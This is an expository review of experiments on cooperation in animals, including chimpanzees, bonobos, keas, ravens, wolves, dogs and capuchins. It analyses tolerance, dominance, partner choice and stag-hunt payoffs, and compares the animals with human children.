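Wild chimpanzees hunt in parties, patrol the borders of their territory and form alliances within their groups, but chimpanzees cooperated much less well in laboratory tests. None of Crawford's seven pairs cooperated until he had trained them. In a later experiment with a similar heavy box, untrained chimpanzees did not learn to cooperate even when paired with trained ones. When Chalmeau gave a group access to his paired handles, only two chimpanzees cooperated consistently, because dominant animals took over the apparatus and kept the others away.

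These failures could mean that the chimpanzees did not understand joint work, or merely that some of them were afraid to stand next to their partners. To find out whether fear mattered, Melis and colleagues first gave pairs of chimpanzees food they could get without working together, and recorded which pairs shared it. They then gave the same pairs the loose-string task without training them to cooperate. Pairs that had shared food were more likely to pull together. Low-ranking chimpanzees seemed unwilling to risk an attack by an intolerant partner, even when staying away meant that neither animal ate.

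The sharing test came first, so a pair's success at pulling can't have caused its tolerance. But something else could have caused both, such as the two animals being less nervous around the platform. Comparing the same animal with different partners, as researchers later did with ravens, would help to rule this out.

### Bonobos, chimpanzees and food in one dish

If tolerance matters between pairs, it may also explain differences between species. Hare, Melis and colleagues (2007), in *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task*, tested two hypotheses. The hunting hypothesis predicted that chimpanzees would cooperate better than bonobos, because at the time observers had reported cooperative hunting only in chimpanzees. The emotional-reactivity hypothesis predicted that the calmer bonobos would do better, because animals that readily react to each other with fear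 and aggression cooperate less well.

To measure tolerance, the researchers first gave pairs of apes a platform with dishes 2.7 metres apart and varied how they placed the fruit on it. Across six trials, both bonobos in a pair ate in 4.4 trials on average, compared with 2.8 for chimpanzees. The gap was widest in the four trials with all the food in one dish, when both bonobos ate in 2.4 trials on average and both chimpanzees in one.

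The same apes then had to pull the platform in together, with plenty of fruit in each dish. Four of eight bonobo pairs and 11 of 16 chimpanzee pairs succeeded at least once in six trials, and the average number of successes did not differ reliably between the species. Under the hunting hypothesis, chimpanzees should have done better, but the difference in their favor is too weak to support it.

A year later, Hare and colleagues tested 12 apes of each species again, this time also with four small pieces of food in a single central dish. The two species still did equally well when the food was spread out. With the single dish, the bonobos cooperated more often, whether with a partner of the opposite sex or a new partner of the same sex. When a pair of chimpanzees brought in the single dish, one took at least 93% of the food, while no bonobo took more than 68%.

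By these figures, the other chimpanzee received on average no more than 0.28 of a piece per success, while the other bonobo received at least 1.28. If the effort of pulling offsets the value of half a piece, a selfish bonobo has reason to pull and a selfish low-ranking chimpanzee does not. The chimpanzees may therefore have understood the task and still refused. They had pulled well when the food was spread out, and five of their six pairs had far more practice than the bonobos.

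Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, repeated the tolerance test and the final pulling test at Leipzig Zoo. The bonobos again cooperated more than the chimpanzees when the food was in one dish, and about as often when it was spread out. But this time the bonobos were not clearly more tolerant, since the two species shared food about equally often in an analysis that accounted for age, sex and kinship.

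Within each species, pairs that had shared food more often cooperated more, but this tolerance did not explain the difference between the species. Nolte and colleagues found that only two of the nine bonobo pairs ever shared the single dish after pulling it in, so the prospect of a share is unlikely to be the only reason bonobos kept working. They suggest that bonobos may pay closer attention to a partner's face and signals, but nobody has tested whether this helps them cooperate.

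The zoo allowed much less food than Hare's team had used in the tolerance test, and bonobos may be especially willing to share large amounts. The keepers also did not allow adult male and female bonobos to be tested together. This second restriction probably made the bonobos look more tolerant than they were, which makes it more striking that they did not do better in the comparison.

Tolerance is not sufficient either. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes an experiment in which only pairs of female bonobos cooperated. The male chimpanzees did not, although they tolerated each other well and people who knew them judged that they got on.

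### When dominant animals hold back

A dominant animal can prevent cooperation by chasing its partner from the apparatus before there is any food to divide. In *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, Schwing, Meaux and colleagues (2021) studied this with eight keas that could move around freely. Food was stuck to the bottom of a wooden box, and the bottom dropped down when birds pulled all the attached chains at once. The box could have up to four chains, each needing its own bird. As with Crawford's heavy box, a bird that pulled too early could try again.

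Each kea had learned to open the box alone with one chain. With two chains, pairs failed in more than 130 trials, mostly because the higher-ranking bird chased the other away as soon as it approached. The researchers then put the box in front of all 16 adults in the group. While Jo, the highest-ranking bird, was trying to defend it, two middle-ranking birds each took a chain and opened it. Three trials later Jo stopped defending the box and pulled a chain himself. The researchers removed the top-ranking birds one at a time to give the rest a turn, and the group succeeded in 40 of 42 trials.

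After this session, small groups succeeded in 28% of first trials with two chains, 27% with three and 71% with four. The four-chain trials came last, when the birds had the most practice, so the higher success rate does not show that larger teams work better. A single bird also couldn't defend four chains, but with three, a dominant bird in the middle could reach both its neighbours.

Schwing and colleagues conclude that the dominant keas had learned restraint. These birds did chase others less in the successful trials, but this comparison is partly circular, because a trial in which birds keep chasing each other is likely to fail. In the later trials that failed, the birds chased each other about as much as they had before the group session. The group session also taught every trained bird that the box could open with two chains, so restraint may not have been the only change.

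An experiment with vervet monkeys isolates restraint better. Fruteau and colleagues trained a low-ranking female in each group to open a container of food that the whole group could then eat. She would not open it while higher-ranking monkeys were within about 10 metres. The dominant monkeys learned to stay outside that range, one by one, starting with the highest-ranking. They also ate most of the food, so even a monkey that cared only about its own meal had reason to keep its distance.

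Captive spotted hyenas needed less teaching, and after plenty of solo practice they succeeded almost at once. Drea and Carter (2009) hung pairs of ropes from a platform that dropped food when two animals pulled together. Groups that contained a dominant animal did much worse than groups without one. When hyenas had little solo practice, pairs mostly failed but groups of four succeeded in every trial, and pairs did better after working in a group. As with the keas, being in a larger group seems to have got cooperation started, although four animals are also more likely than two to pull together by chance.

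### Bonds, boldness and being cheated

*Tolerance and reward equity predict cooperation in ravens (Corvus corax)* describes a loose-string experiment by Massen, Ritter and Bugnyar that compared the same birds with many partners. The researchers first measured which birds would feed side by side from two separate strings. Seven ravens then had access to a platform as a group and could choose their partners. They succeeded in 66% of 600 trials without any training. When the researchers later tested these seven and two others in all 36 possible pairs, success fell to 27% of 1,152 trials, and fifteen pairs never succeeded.

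In both settings, birds that tolerated each other succeeded more often. This is better evidence that tolerance helps than comparing separate pairs would be, because each bird worked with partners it tolerated and partners it did not. Relatives also succeeded more often. In the assigned pairs, they succeeded in about 19 of 32 trials, compared with 7 for unrelated birds.

The researchers suggest that the ravens did better in the group because they could choose their partners. Chance may also have played a large part. In the earlier example, two animals that each pull with probability 0.1 in any second succeed about 5% of the time. If there are seven such animals, and those pulling together take different ends, the chance that at least one pulls in a given second is 0.52 and the chance that at least two do is 0.15, so the group succeeds about 29% of the time even if no animal chooses a partner.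 This doesn't explain the whole gap, but it means that group and pair scores are not directly comparable.

Each successful pull brought in two pieces of cheese, one for each bird. Sometimes one raven, usually the higher-ranking, drove the other away and took both. A bird that got nothing was less likely to pull in the next trial, and the pair was less likely to succeed again. A raven that had taken both pieces once was even more likely to do so the next time.

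The researchers compare the cheated birds' behaviour to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. A simpler explanation is that the birds pulled less because their last pull had gone unrewarded. The four-number learner described earlier would also pull less after an empty trial, without detecting any cheating. Massen's team reply that simple learning wouldn't depend on the partner, whereas ravens paired with a friend resumed cooperating sooner. But birds that tolerate each other cooperate more anyway, so their quicker recovery may not be a response to cheating. A better test would give a cheated raven a different partner in the next trial. If the raven were responding to the cheat, it should pull as usual with the new partner.

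The keas, by contrast, kept pulling in later trials even though they sometimes helped to open the box and got none of the food. Schwing and colleagues think a kea may have treated the box like a slot machine that pays out only now and then.

Friendship may help mainly because friends tolerate each other at close range. Asakawa-Haas and colleagues (2016), in *Partner Choice in Raven (Corvus corax) Cooperation*, added two newcomers to a group of nine ravens. The birds chose partners that they tolerated nearby, whether or not they were from the same group. Schwing, Jocteur and colleagues (2016), in *Kea cooperate better with sharing affiliates*, found that closely bonded keas cooperated better, but this advantage disappeared once the birds had learned in training to watch what a partner was doing.

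Bonds also matter outside the laboratory. Molesti and Majolo set up a loose-string platform for wild Barbary macaques in Morocco and let them come and go. Of the 26 monkeys that passed solo training, 22 went on to cooperate without further training. Tolerance predicted which pairs would start working together, and strongly bonded partners succeeded more often. Stealing was rare, perhaps because the monkeys could avoid partners that were likely to steal. *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action* reports that wild hyenas were more likely to help mob lions when close relatives or strongly bonded companions were involved, and after greeting one another. A failed attack on a lion can be fatal, so bonds seem to matter even when the stakes are high.

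Temperament also affects how well pairs cooperate. Scheid and Noë tested 13 rooks that they had classed as bold or shy. Some pairs succeeded every time and others never did, but every bird did better with a bolder partner. A bold rook goes to the string promptly, which may encourage a shy one to follow. This does not require either bird to understand the other's role, and the rooks usually pulled immediately when they should have waited. In Morocco, however, macaques with similar temperaments were more likely to start cooperating, so one partner's boldness is not always the deciding factor.

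### Wolves and dogs

Wolves and dogs are a good test of what makes species differ, because they are very closely related and researchers can raise them in the same way. One view is that domestication made dogs more tolerant of both people and other dogs, so dogs should cooperate better than wolves. Under the emotional-reactivity hypothesis, described in *Social learning from humans or conspecifics*, dogs became less fearful of people, so they should cooperate better than wolves with human partners but about equally well with their own kind. A third view is that wolves should cooperate better because they depend on their pack to hunt, whereas free-ranging dogs mostly scavenge alone.

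Wolves did much better than dogs in the loose-string task at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, where people raised both species by hand and kept them in packs. *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* (Marshall-Pescini, Basin and Range, 2018) summarises the first experiment, published in 2017. Without training, five of seven wolf pairs succeeded at least once, in 3% to 56% of their trials. Only one of eight dog pairs succeeded, in a single trial. After solo training, three of four wolf pairs succeeded in 14% to 92% of trials, while one of six dog pairs succeeded once.

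The dogs rarely fought. Typically, one dog worked at the ropes while the other stood by or wandered off, so they almost never pulled together and had little chance to learn that the task required it. The review *The Indispensable Dog* describes similar behaviour around food. When researchers gave a carcass to wolf packs and dog packs, low-ranking wolves ate nearly as much as dominant ones, but dominant dogs kept the carcass to themselves. In a test with pairs, low-ranking dogs did not dare to approach.

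If avoidance was the problem, a dominant dog that knew it needed its partner might be more tolerant, making cooperation easier. In the 2018 study, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues trained the top-ranking dogs of two packs with a pet dog until they would wait 30 seconds for a partner. A third expert dog had already succeeded with its own partner. The researchers then paired each expert with a less experienced member of its pack and compared these pairs with wolf pairs formed the same way.

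| Pair | Wolves | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither animal had succeeded before | 11% (7 pairs) | 0.3% (8 pairs) |
| Dominant animal was an expert | 63% (5 pairs) | 19% (6 pairs) |

An expert partner helped both dogs and wolves, but dogs with an expert did only about as well as wolves without one. Just one of the six dog pairs did well enough to move on to the harder tests. That pair succeeded in 77% of trials with two platforms 10 metres apart, and the less experienced dog waited for its late partner in 42%.

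This result weakens the avoidance explanation, because in pairs with an expert, both dogs were at the apparatus together as often as both wolves were but still succeeded less. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest that wolves may better understand how the parts of the task fit together, since another study had found them better than dogs at reasoning about causes. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the gap, because the expert dogs had trained at least as hard as the expert wolves. It is also unlikely that dogs are generally unable to learn such tasks, because the mixed-breed dogs near Vienna described earlier learned to wait for a human partner.

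For wolves, relationships seem to matter more than individual ability. *What matters for cooperation?* found this by comparing the effects of friendship, rank and tolerance with those of self-control, learning speed, causal understanding and persistence. Friendly pairs of dogs also did better than less friendly ones in the 2018 experiment.

Pet dogs did much better than the pack dogs. In *Behavioural coordination of dogs in a cooperative problem-solving task with a conspecific*, Ostojić and Clayton (2014) found that all five pairs they tested solved the loose-string task within 60 trials. The partners lived in the same household, where owners often teach dogs not to fight over food. This suggests that experience can overcome avoidance. However, only 11 of the original 29 dogs passed the solo training, so the pairs came from the best learners. Their success shows that dogs can cooperate on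 this task, but not how well an ordinary pet would do.

It is also unclear which dogs are typical. *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* cites estimates that 76% to 83% of the world's dogs range freely, so pets are a minority. Pack dogs live more like most dogs than pets do, but people raised these ones by hand and fed them, so they never had to scavenge. The results fit the view that wolves cooperate better because they depend on their pack, but they fit equally well with the view that dogs learn to avoid conflict over food as they grow up. Comparing littermates, some raised as pets and others in packs, would help to separate these explanations.

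### Why species scores are hard to compare

Studies of different species have found opposite results on whether partners cooperate better when they are close in rank or far apart, so a few experiments are a weak basis for a general rule.

| Animals | Pairs that did better | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees in Suchak's group | Close in rank | Less competition, or less fear of approaching |
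| Wolves | Close in rank | Senior wolves lead hunts together and may watch each other closely |
| Keas | Close in rank, in one of two analyses | A much stronger bird can take over the box more easily |
| Dogs | Far apart in rank | Less competition |
| Ravens in assigned pairs | Far apart in rank | Less competition |

Researchers have used reduced competition to explain both patterns. Two animals of similar rank may compete less because neither can take the food from the other, or compete more because neither will give way. Both accounts are plausible, but reduced competition doesn't yet explain much if it can account for either result. The samples are also small, with five wolf pairs and six dog pairs in the 2018 experiment.

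The main comparison of wolves and dogs also rests on a small sample. Six of the 15 untrained pairs succeeded, and five of those six were wolf pairs. If the two species were equally likely to succeed and every pair were independent, at least five of the six successful pairs would be wolf pairs about 3.5% of the time. If one successful wolf pair had failed instead, the probability of a result at least as favourable to wolves would be 10%. The pairs weren't fully independent either, because some animals had already failed with another partner. The later experiments make the wolves' advantage more convincing, but they used animals from the same centre.

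Animals from one zoo or centre may also share habits that others of their species lack, and tolerance varies a great deal from one chimpanzee group to another. The Leipzig experiment included 62 pairs in the pulling test, but they all came from one group of bonobos and one group of chimpanzees. Testing more pairs from those groups could not show whether the difference was between the two species or only between the two groups.

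The apparatus can favour one species over another. Capuchins, for example, failed with levers but succeeded with a tray. Schwing and colleagues point out that the monkeys with the tray were also in separate cages, whereas those with the levers were in a group and could interfere with each other. A partition lets animals show what they understand without fear of their partner, but it also removes one of the main obstacles to cooperation in nature. A species with a strict hierarchy might therefore seem highly cooperative when tested with a partition but fail to cooperate without one.

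Differences in training make species hard to compare, as in the delay tests, where fixed and gradually lengthening delays gave different results. The ravens in Massen's experiment had no training, the pet dogs had passed a demanding course, and most of Hare's chimpanzees had taken part in earlier experiments on the same task. A ranking of these species by success rate would partly reflect these differences.

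Hunger and interest in the food matter too. In the raven group, the top birds sometimes controlled the platform until they had eaten enough. The ravens' success in pairs rose over time, but so did their useless solitary pulls, which suggests they had become keener rather than better at the task. Some animals may also prefer to work alone, a possibility that recent experiments have tested in capuchins and pet dogs. If so, a low score on a joint task would be weak evidence of their ability.

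Researchers also rarely test a random sample of pairs. Hare's team chose the most tolerant chimpanzees for their final experiment, and bonobos matched to them in age and sex. This gave the chimpanzees a fair chance, but the results don't describe average pairs. At Leipzig, researchers stopped testing some chimpanzee pairs because of aggression or fear. Leaving out such pairs is necessary for the animals' welfare, but it removes the cases in which intolerance would have prevented cooperation.

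A fairer comparison would use one apparatus and the same training for several groups of each species, test animals both with and without a partition, and count the pairs that had to drop out. Nobody has done this across a wide range of species.

### Did cooperative ability evolve more than once?

Heaney and colleagues argued that the success of keas, chimpanzees and elephants in similar tests points to convergent evolution, in which lineages evolve a similar trait independently. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and many of its descendants live mostly solitary lives. It seems more likely that cooperative ability evolved several times than that this ancestor had it and most of its descendants lost it.

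This argument depends on knowing which animals lack the ability. If six distantly related species pass a test and all their close relatives fail it, the simplest explanation is that the ability evolved six times independently. But if the relatives failed because of poor training or intolerant partners, all of them might have the ability, and it could have evolved just once. Ravens failed the delay test in 2015 and passed it in 2016, so a family tree drawn in 2015 would have wrongly marked them as lacking the ability.

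The answer also depends on what the tests measure. Even the four-number learner could master a loose-string task, and learning from reward is widespread among animals. Success across species may therefore come from an old, general ability to learn, combined with enough tolerance to stand side by side. Tolerance may well have evolved many times, but that wouldn't show that an understanding of joint work did too.

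Selection for tolerance could improve cooperation as a side effect. Hare and colleagues cite an experiment in which people bred foxes to be less fearful and aggressive towards humans. The tame foxes were better than ordinary ones at using human gestures to find food, although nobody had selected them for this. Hare's team suggest that bonobos may have changed in a similar way, through selection against aggression in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. The Leipzig results make this less certain, since bonobos there cooperated more without being clearly more tolerant.

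Correctly predicting which species will do well would be better evidence for convergence, but so far such predictions have a mixed record. Giant otters did no better than small-clawed otters, although researchers had expected them to. Massen's team chose ravens partly because their social lives are as complex as those of chimpanzees, but the birds did not wait for their partners. Wolves did beat dogs, as their reliance on group hunting would suggest, but this is only one comparison, and the two populations also differ in other ways. Duguid and Melis call for data from many more species, including social carnivores that depend on group hunting more than chimpanzees do, and marmosets, which share the care of their young.

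## Do animals cooperate when they could work alone?

In a loose-string task, an animal can get food only by working with a partner, whether or not it likes company. Success therefore doesn't show whether the animal is predisposed to cooperate. To measure that, an experimenter has to give the animal the option of getting food alone. If it keeps choosing joint work when working alone would bring the same food, it must be getting something else out of the joint work.

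The two options also have to give the animal the same reward. In the door experiment by Melis and her colleagues, chimpanzees that could pull in the food alone usually left their partner locked out. But they would have had to give up half of the food to let the partner in, so even a chimpanzee that liked company might have made the same choice.

### The same food, alone or together

Rekers, Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Children, but not chimpanzees, prefer to collaborate*, suspected that humans and chimpanzees differ in how much they like joint work as well as in how well they understand it. They tested three-year-olds from German kindergartens and chimpanzees at a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. According to Moir (2011), each participant could go to one of two boards that held food, bananas for the chimpanzees and gummy frogs for the children. The participant could pull both ends of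 the rope at one board, but needed a partner in the next room to pull one end at the other.

The children chose the joint board in 78% of trials. The chimpanzees chose it in 58%, which is not reliably different from chance. The partner received food whichever board the participant chose, so each board was worth 1 + *w* to the participant, where *w* is the weight the participant gives to the partner's reward. Caring about the partner's reward therefore can't explain the children's preference, which suggests that they liked the joint activity itself.

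Another possible explanation is that the children chose the joint board to keep their partner from eating without working, as happened when they chose the solo board. In a second study, the children never saw their partner receive a reward, and they still chose the joint board 81% of the time. This makes the explanation unlikely, although the children could still have guessed what their partner was getting.

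Bullinger, Melis and Tomasello (2011), in *Chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes, prefer individual over collaborative strategies towards goals*, gave a similar choice to 12 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee entered a central room with a door on either side, and opening one door closed off the other. One door led to a platform that a chimpanzee could pull in alone, because the researchers had knotted its rope ends together. The other led to a platform whose rope ends lay 2.8 metres apart, where a partner was waiting. The chimpanzee got two pieces of banana either way. The researchers had paired chimpanzees that tolerated each other and had checked that each one avoided the joint platform when no partner was there.

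The chimpanzees worked alone in 72% of trials. Six of the 12 preferred the solo platform, and only one, a male called Kalema, preferred the joint one. He was competing for rank at the time, and the researchers suggest he may have been looking for allies.

To reduce competition over food, the researchers replaced the banana in half of the trials with empty bowls, which the chimpanzees could take to the experimenter to have filled. They still usually chose to work alone, in 77% of the trials with bowls and 66% of those with food.

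The researchers then put three pieces of banana on the joint platform and left two on the solo one. The same chimpanzees now chose to work together in 92% of trials, so one extra piece was enough to outweigh whatever had put them off joint work. The only chimpanzee that did not clearly switch was a very low-ranking female, who may have avoided company whenever food was around.

Bullinger and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees choose joint work for the food it brings and do not enjoy it for its own sake. The result doesn't show that they were indifferent to their partners. Working together also fed the partner, so to a chimpanzee with a *w* of 0.2 the joint option was worth 2.4 pieces and the solo option 2. It would still have worked alone if its dislike of eating beside another chimpanzee outweighed the extra 0.4 of a piece. A selfish chimpanzee with only a slight dislike of company would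 also have worked alone.

The researchers accept that their chimpanzees may have been avoiding shared meals rather than joint work. The partner was in the same room in Uganda and next door in Congo, which could explain why only the chimpanzees in Uganda avoided the joint option. The two groups also had different histories, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Later summaries sometimes confuse the two results. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* states that chimpanzees would rather get food alone if they can, but also reports that they choose the two options equally often, which would mean they have no preference. Neither experiment found that chimpanzees as a group prefer to work together when the food is the same. Whether they prefer to work alone seems to depend on the conditions.

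### Trust and regard in the stag hunt

Outside the laboratory, cooperating often pays more than working alone but can fail. The stag hunt is a game with this structure. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or they can catch a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 3 and a hare is worth 1. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first:

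| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Like the pulling game, this one has two stable outcomes: either both players hunt stag or both hunt hare. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do.

Let *p* be the probability that B hunts stag. A selfish animal gets 3*p* on average from hunting stag and 1 from hunting hare, so it should hunt stag if *p* is above 1/3.

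Now suppose A gives B's reward a weight of *w*. If B hunts hare, B gets 1 whatever A does, so B's reward doesn't affect A's choice. If B hunts stag, B gets 3 if A joins in and nothing otherwise. Hunting stag is therefore worth *p*(3 + 3*w*) to A, compared with 1 for hunting hare. A should hunt stag if *p* is above 1/(3 + 3*w*).

This threshold is 2/9, or about 22%, for an animal with a *w* of 0.5, and 2/3 for one with a *w* of −0.5. An animal with a *w* below −2/3 should never hunt stag, however reliable its partner.

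An animal that hunts stag may therefore trust its partner, care about its partner's reward, or both. For example, a selfish animal that expects its partner to join in 40% of the time should hunt stag, and so should an animal with a *w* of 0.5 that expects this only 25% of the time. An experimenter could separate trust from concern for the partner's reward by giving the partner the same food whatever happens, as Rekers and her colleagues did. The threshold would then be 1/3 whatever the animal's *w*. But the partner would no longer have a reason to hunt stag, so it would have to be a person or a specially trained animal.

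An animal could show this kind of trust without any belief about its partner. If it remembered only the average reward from each option, it would also switch to the stag once its partner joined in more than a third of the time.

### Chimpanzees and children in the stag hunt

In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) compared low-risk and high-risk versions of the game. In both, each player was already collecting a modest food alone when a better one appeared across the room. To get the better food, both players had to pull ropes at the same time, and a player that left its first food lost it. The players had learned these rules in training.

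In the high-risk version, the researchers made the first food more attractive and masked the sounds that would reveal the partner's decision. In half of the trials, a barrier also kept the partners from seeing each other until both had reached the better food.

| | Both went for the better food | Someone signalled before leaving the first food |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, low risk | 91% | Never |
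| Chimpanzees, high risk | 53% | Never |
| Four-year-olds, low risk | 95–97% | 4% |
| Four-year-olds, high risk | 85% | 48% |

The chimpanzees' 91% may not reflect much coordination. Each chimpanzee left its first food in about 94% of low-risk decisions, so if partners decided independently, both would go for the better food 89% of the time. In the high-risk game, each left in 69% of decisions, and both would go 48% of the time by chance. The actual figure was 53%. The small excess over chance could mean that some pairs were bolder than others.

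Duguid and colleagues think one chimpanzee usually took the lead in the low-risk game and the other followed. The barrier made this harder. Some chimpanzees signalled to their partner, but only once they were waiting at the better food.

The children mostly kept cooperating because they talked. Before either moved, one would often say something like "the balls are there", which gave both of them reason to expect the other to come too. The earlier *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game* (Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) found that a smile and eye contact from an adult partner were enough to make four-year-olds cooperate more. A smile doesn't change the payoffs, so it probably raised the children's estimate of *p*, though it may also have made them like the adult more.

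The chimpanzees and children worked for different foods, which weakens the comparison between them. The hare was diluted fruit syrup for the chimpanzees and chocolate cereal for the children, and the stag was banana for the chimpanzees and gummy bears for the children. If the syrup was worth more to a chimpanzee, relative to the banana, than the cereal was to a child, relative to the gummy bears, the chimpanzees needed a higher *p* to make hunting stag worthwhile. For example, if the hare is worth 2 instead of 1, a selfish animal should hunt stag only if *p* is above two thirds. The chimpanzees may have held back partly for this reason, as well as because they couldn't tell their partner what they were about to do.

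### When nobody explains the game

Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, wanted to compare capuchins, chimpanzees and humans on equal terms. Each player had two tokens, stag and hare, and handed one back to the experimenter. If both players chose stag, each got 4 units of reward. A player who chose hare always got 1, and a player who chose stag got nothing if the partner chose hare. The animals received food and the humans received cash, with a dollar each when both chose stag. The researchers did not explain the payoffs to any of the players, including the humans.

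A selfish player should choose stag here if its partner does so more than a quarter of the time. Even so, few pairs settled on it:

| Players | Pairs that settled on stag |
|---|---|
| Capuchins | 1 of 6 |
| Chimpanzees in Texas | 0 of 10 |
| Chimpanzees in Georgia | 2 of 4 |
| Human students | 5 of 26 |

Ten of the human pairs settled on hare, and eight never chose stag together. A player who tried stag early and got nothing may not have learned the reward for choosing it together. Six of the ten Texas pairs learned to return matching tokens but did not favour the one that earned more. They averaged 2.5 units per trial out of a possible 4.

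Brosnan and colleagues think the Georgia chimpanzees may have done better because they had taken part in interactive tasks from infancy. One of the two successful pairs still chose stag in 99% of trials when a partition hid each animal's choice from the other. But there were only four pairs, all drawn from the same four animals.

Duguid and colleagues object that players who don't know the payoffs may fail because they misunderstand the game, not because they can't coordinate. The students' results support this objection. Nobody would conclude from them that humans are reluctant to cooperate, so the same scores are weak evidence of reluctance in capuchins or chimpanzees.

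Success is also hard to interpret, because animals can reach the stag outcome without predicting their partner's choice. Robinson, Martínez and colleagues (2021) note in *Anything for a cheerio* that capuchins usually reach it in computerised versions of the game, but only when they can see what their partner has already chosen. Rhesus macaques also do well, apparently because they prefer whichever option has yielded more reward on average.

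### Pet dogs with a table of their own

*Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game* reports more success than a more recent experiment on pet dogs, and the difference seems to come mainly from training. Seven of 11 pairs of dogs that lived together cooperated for the better food in their first session. The researchers had first trained each dog to pull with a person, to wait for that person, and then to pull with an experienced dog. Four of the seven pairs still chose the joint option after the researchers swapped the positions of the tables.

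In January 2026, *Pet dogs prefer to work alone* reported tests of 23 pairs of dogs that had been given very little training. The dogs in each pair had lived together for at least a year and did not fight over food. One had learned to pull a rope with its mouth and the other to pull a drawer with its paw. A joint table had a rope at one end and a drawer at the other, and slid forward only if both dogs pulled at the same time with similar force. Each dog also had a smaller table that it could open alone. All the tables stood on a platform that the experimenter turned to a new angle before each trial, so a dog could not succeed by always running to the same side.

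For 11 pairs, the dogs' favorite food was only on the joint table. The other 12 pairs could get it at either kind of table, so they had no reason to work together unless they enjoyed cooperating. Each pair had six sessions of 30 trials. In both groups, both dogs chose the joint table in only 5% of trials, and they chose it less often as the sessions went on.

The joint table rarely yielded food, so this doesn't necessarily mean that dogs dislike joint work. In the group with the better food on the joint table, a dog that went there found its partner there about 29% of the time. When both were there, they got the food in only 21% of trials, often because they gave up after a single pull. A dog therefore got food on about 6% of its visits to the joint table, compared with at least 90% at its own table. For a selfish dog, the joint table would have been the better choice only if the better food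 was worth about 15 times as much as the ordinary food. Even a dog that cared about its partner's food as much as its own would have needed it to be worth seven or eight times as much.

The procedure may also have favoured the solo tables. Sixteen dogs stopped responding in the first session, and the experimenter encouraged them to use the solo tables until they started again. One pair of border collies, Aquila and Nox, both chose the joint table in 44% of trials but succeeded in only 16% of those.

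Other pet dogs had cooperated with their owners on the same apparatus, and they did so more often when the best food was available only at the joint table. Cooperating owners matched the dog's timing, which made the joint table much easier to open. The dogs' reluctance to work with each other probably came more from the low chance of success than from a general preference for working alone.

### Capuchins free to choose their partners

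In *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, Baruah, Call and Seed (2026) let two groups at Edinburgh Zoo choose whether to cooperate and with whom. The East group had 22 monkeys and the West group 18. For six one-hour sessions, each group had four small boxes that a monkey could open alone by pressing a lever, and one large box with a lever at each end. If two monkeys pressed both levers at once, containers of grapes, apple and raisins with peanut butter rose within reach. The small boxes held plainer food, such as peanuts and maize.

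Both groups had practised with the small boxes but had no training in working together. The East group cooperated 306 times and the West group 54 times, and more than half of the monkeys in each group took part at least once. Pairs that tolerated each other at food were more likely to cooperate, but pairs that spent more time close together were not.

The researchers also counted how often a monkey pressed a lever with and without another monkey beside the box. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the average number of presses per monkey in each session.

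| Group and box | Partner absent | Partner present |
|---|---|---|
| East, joint box | 2.35 | 3.30 |
| East, solo boxes | 10.32 | 6.84 |
| West, joint box | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| West, solo boxes | 2.71 | 2.62 |

Monkeys in the East group pressed more when another monkey was present, but only at the joint box, where a partner was useful. If company had merely excited them, they should have pressed more at both kinds of box. This is some evidence that they were sensitive to the need for a partner, though the effect at the joint box was barely statistically significant. They may have pressed less at the small boxes because a companion got in the way, so the drop there doesn't show that they understood the difference between the boxes.

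The West group pressed about as often with a partner as without one. Its monkeys began to press the joint box more with a partner as the sessions went on, so they may have needed more time. The East group had cooperated nearly six times as often, so its members had many more chances to learn that food came when another monkey was at the other end. Baruah and colleagues saw no monkey gesture to a partner or try to fetch one.

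These capuchins worked together even when they could have worked alone, which the pet dogs rarely did. But the joint box held better food, so their choice isn't evidence that they enjoyed cooperating. The experiment was not designed to measure how the payoffs affected the monkeys' decisions.

### Are humans unusually keen to collaborate?

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a co-author of both the Congo and the Uganda experiments, argues that humans have a special motivation to do things together. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) summarises his theory before criticising it. According to the theory, humans can form a joint goal that both partners know they share, while other apes use a partner as a means to their own ends. In his account, this human ability evolved about 400,000 years ago, when early humans came to depend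 on hunting and scavenging together, and partners who cooperated well were more likely to be chosen again.

In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had an adult play and solve problems with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees. At a set point, the adult stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to bring the adult back in, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees also took no interest in the purely social games.

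Only three chimpanzees were tested. Even if half of all young chimpanzees would try to re-engage a partner, a sample of three would include none of them one time in eight. The partner was also a human, which may have mattered more to the chimpanzees than to the children. Chimpanzees sometimes urge on a chimpanzee partner, as Bimba did with Bula. Tomasello could reply that Bimba wanted the food, as his theory predicts. Giving an animal the choice between working alone and working with a partner is therefore a better test, because it shows whether the animal wants a partner it doesn't need.

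Sauciuc and Persson's first objection is that rearing could affect how much apes like working together. Apes that grow up in close contact with people are better at following a pointing finger, which Tomasello's theory treats as a sign of cooperative understanding, and other apes can learn to do it quickly. The chimpanzees in Uganda were orphans taken in by the sanctuary, so they may not be typical of their species, although it is unclear whether their early experience made them more or less sociable.

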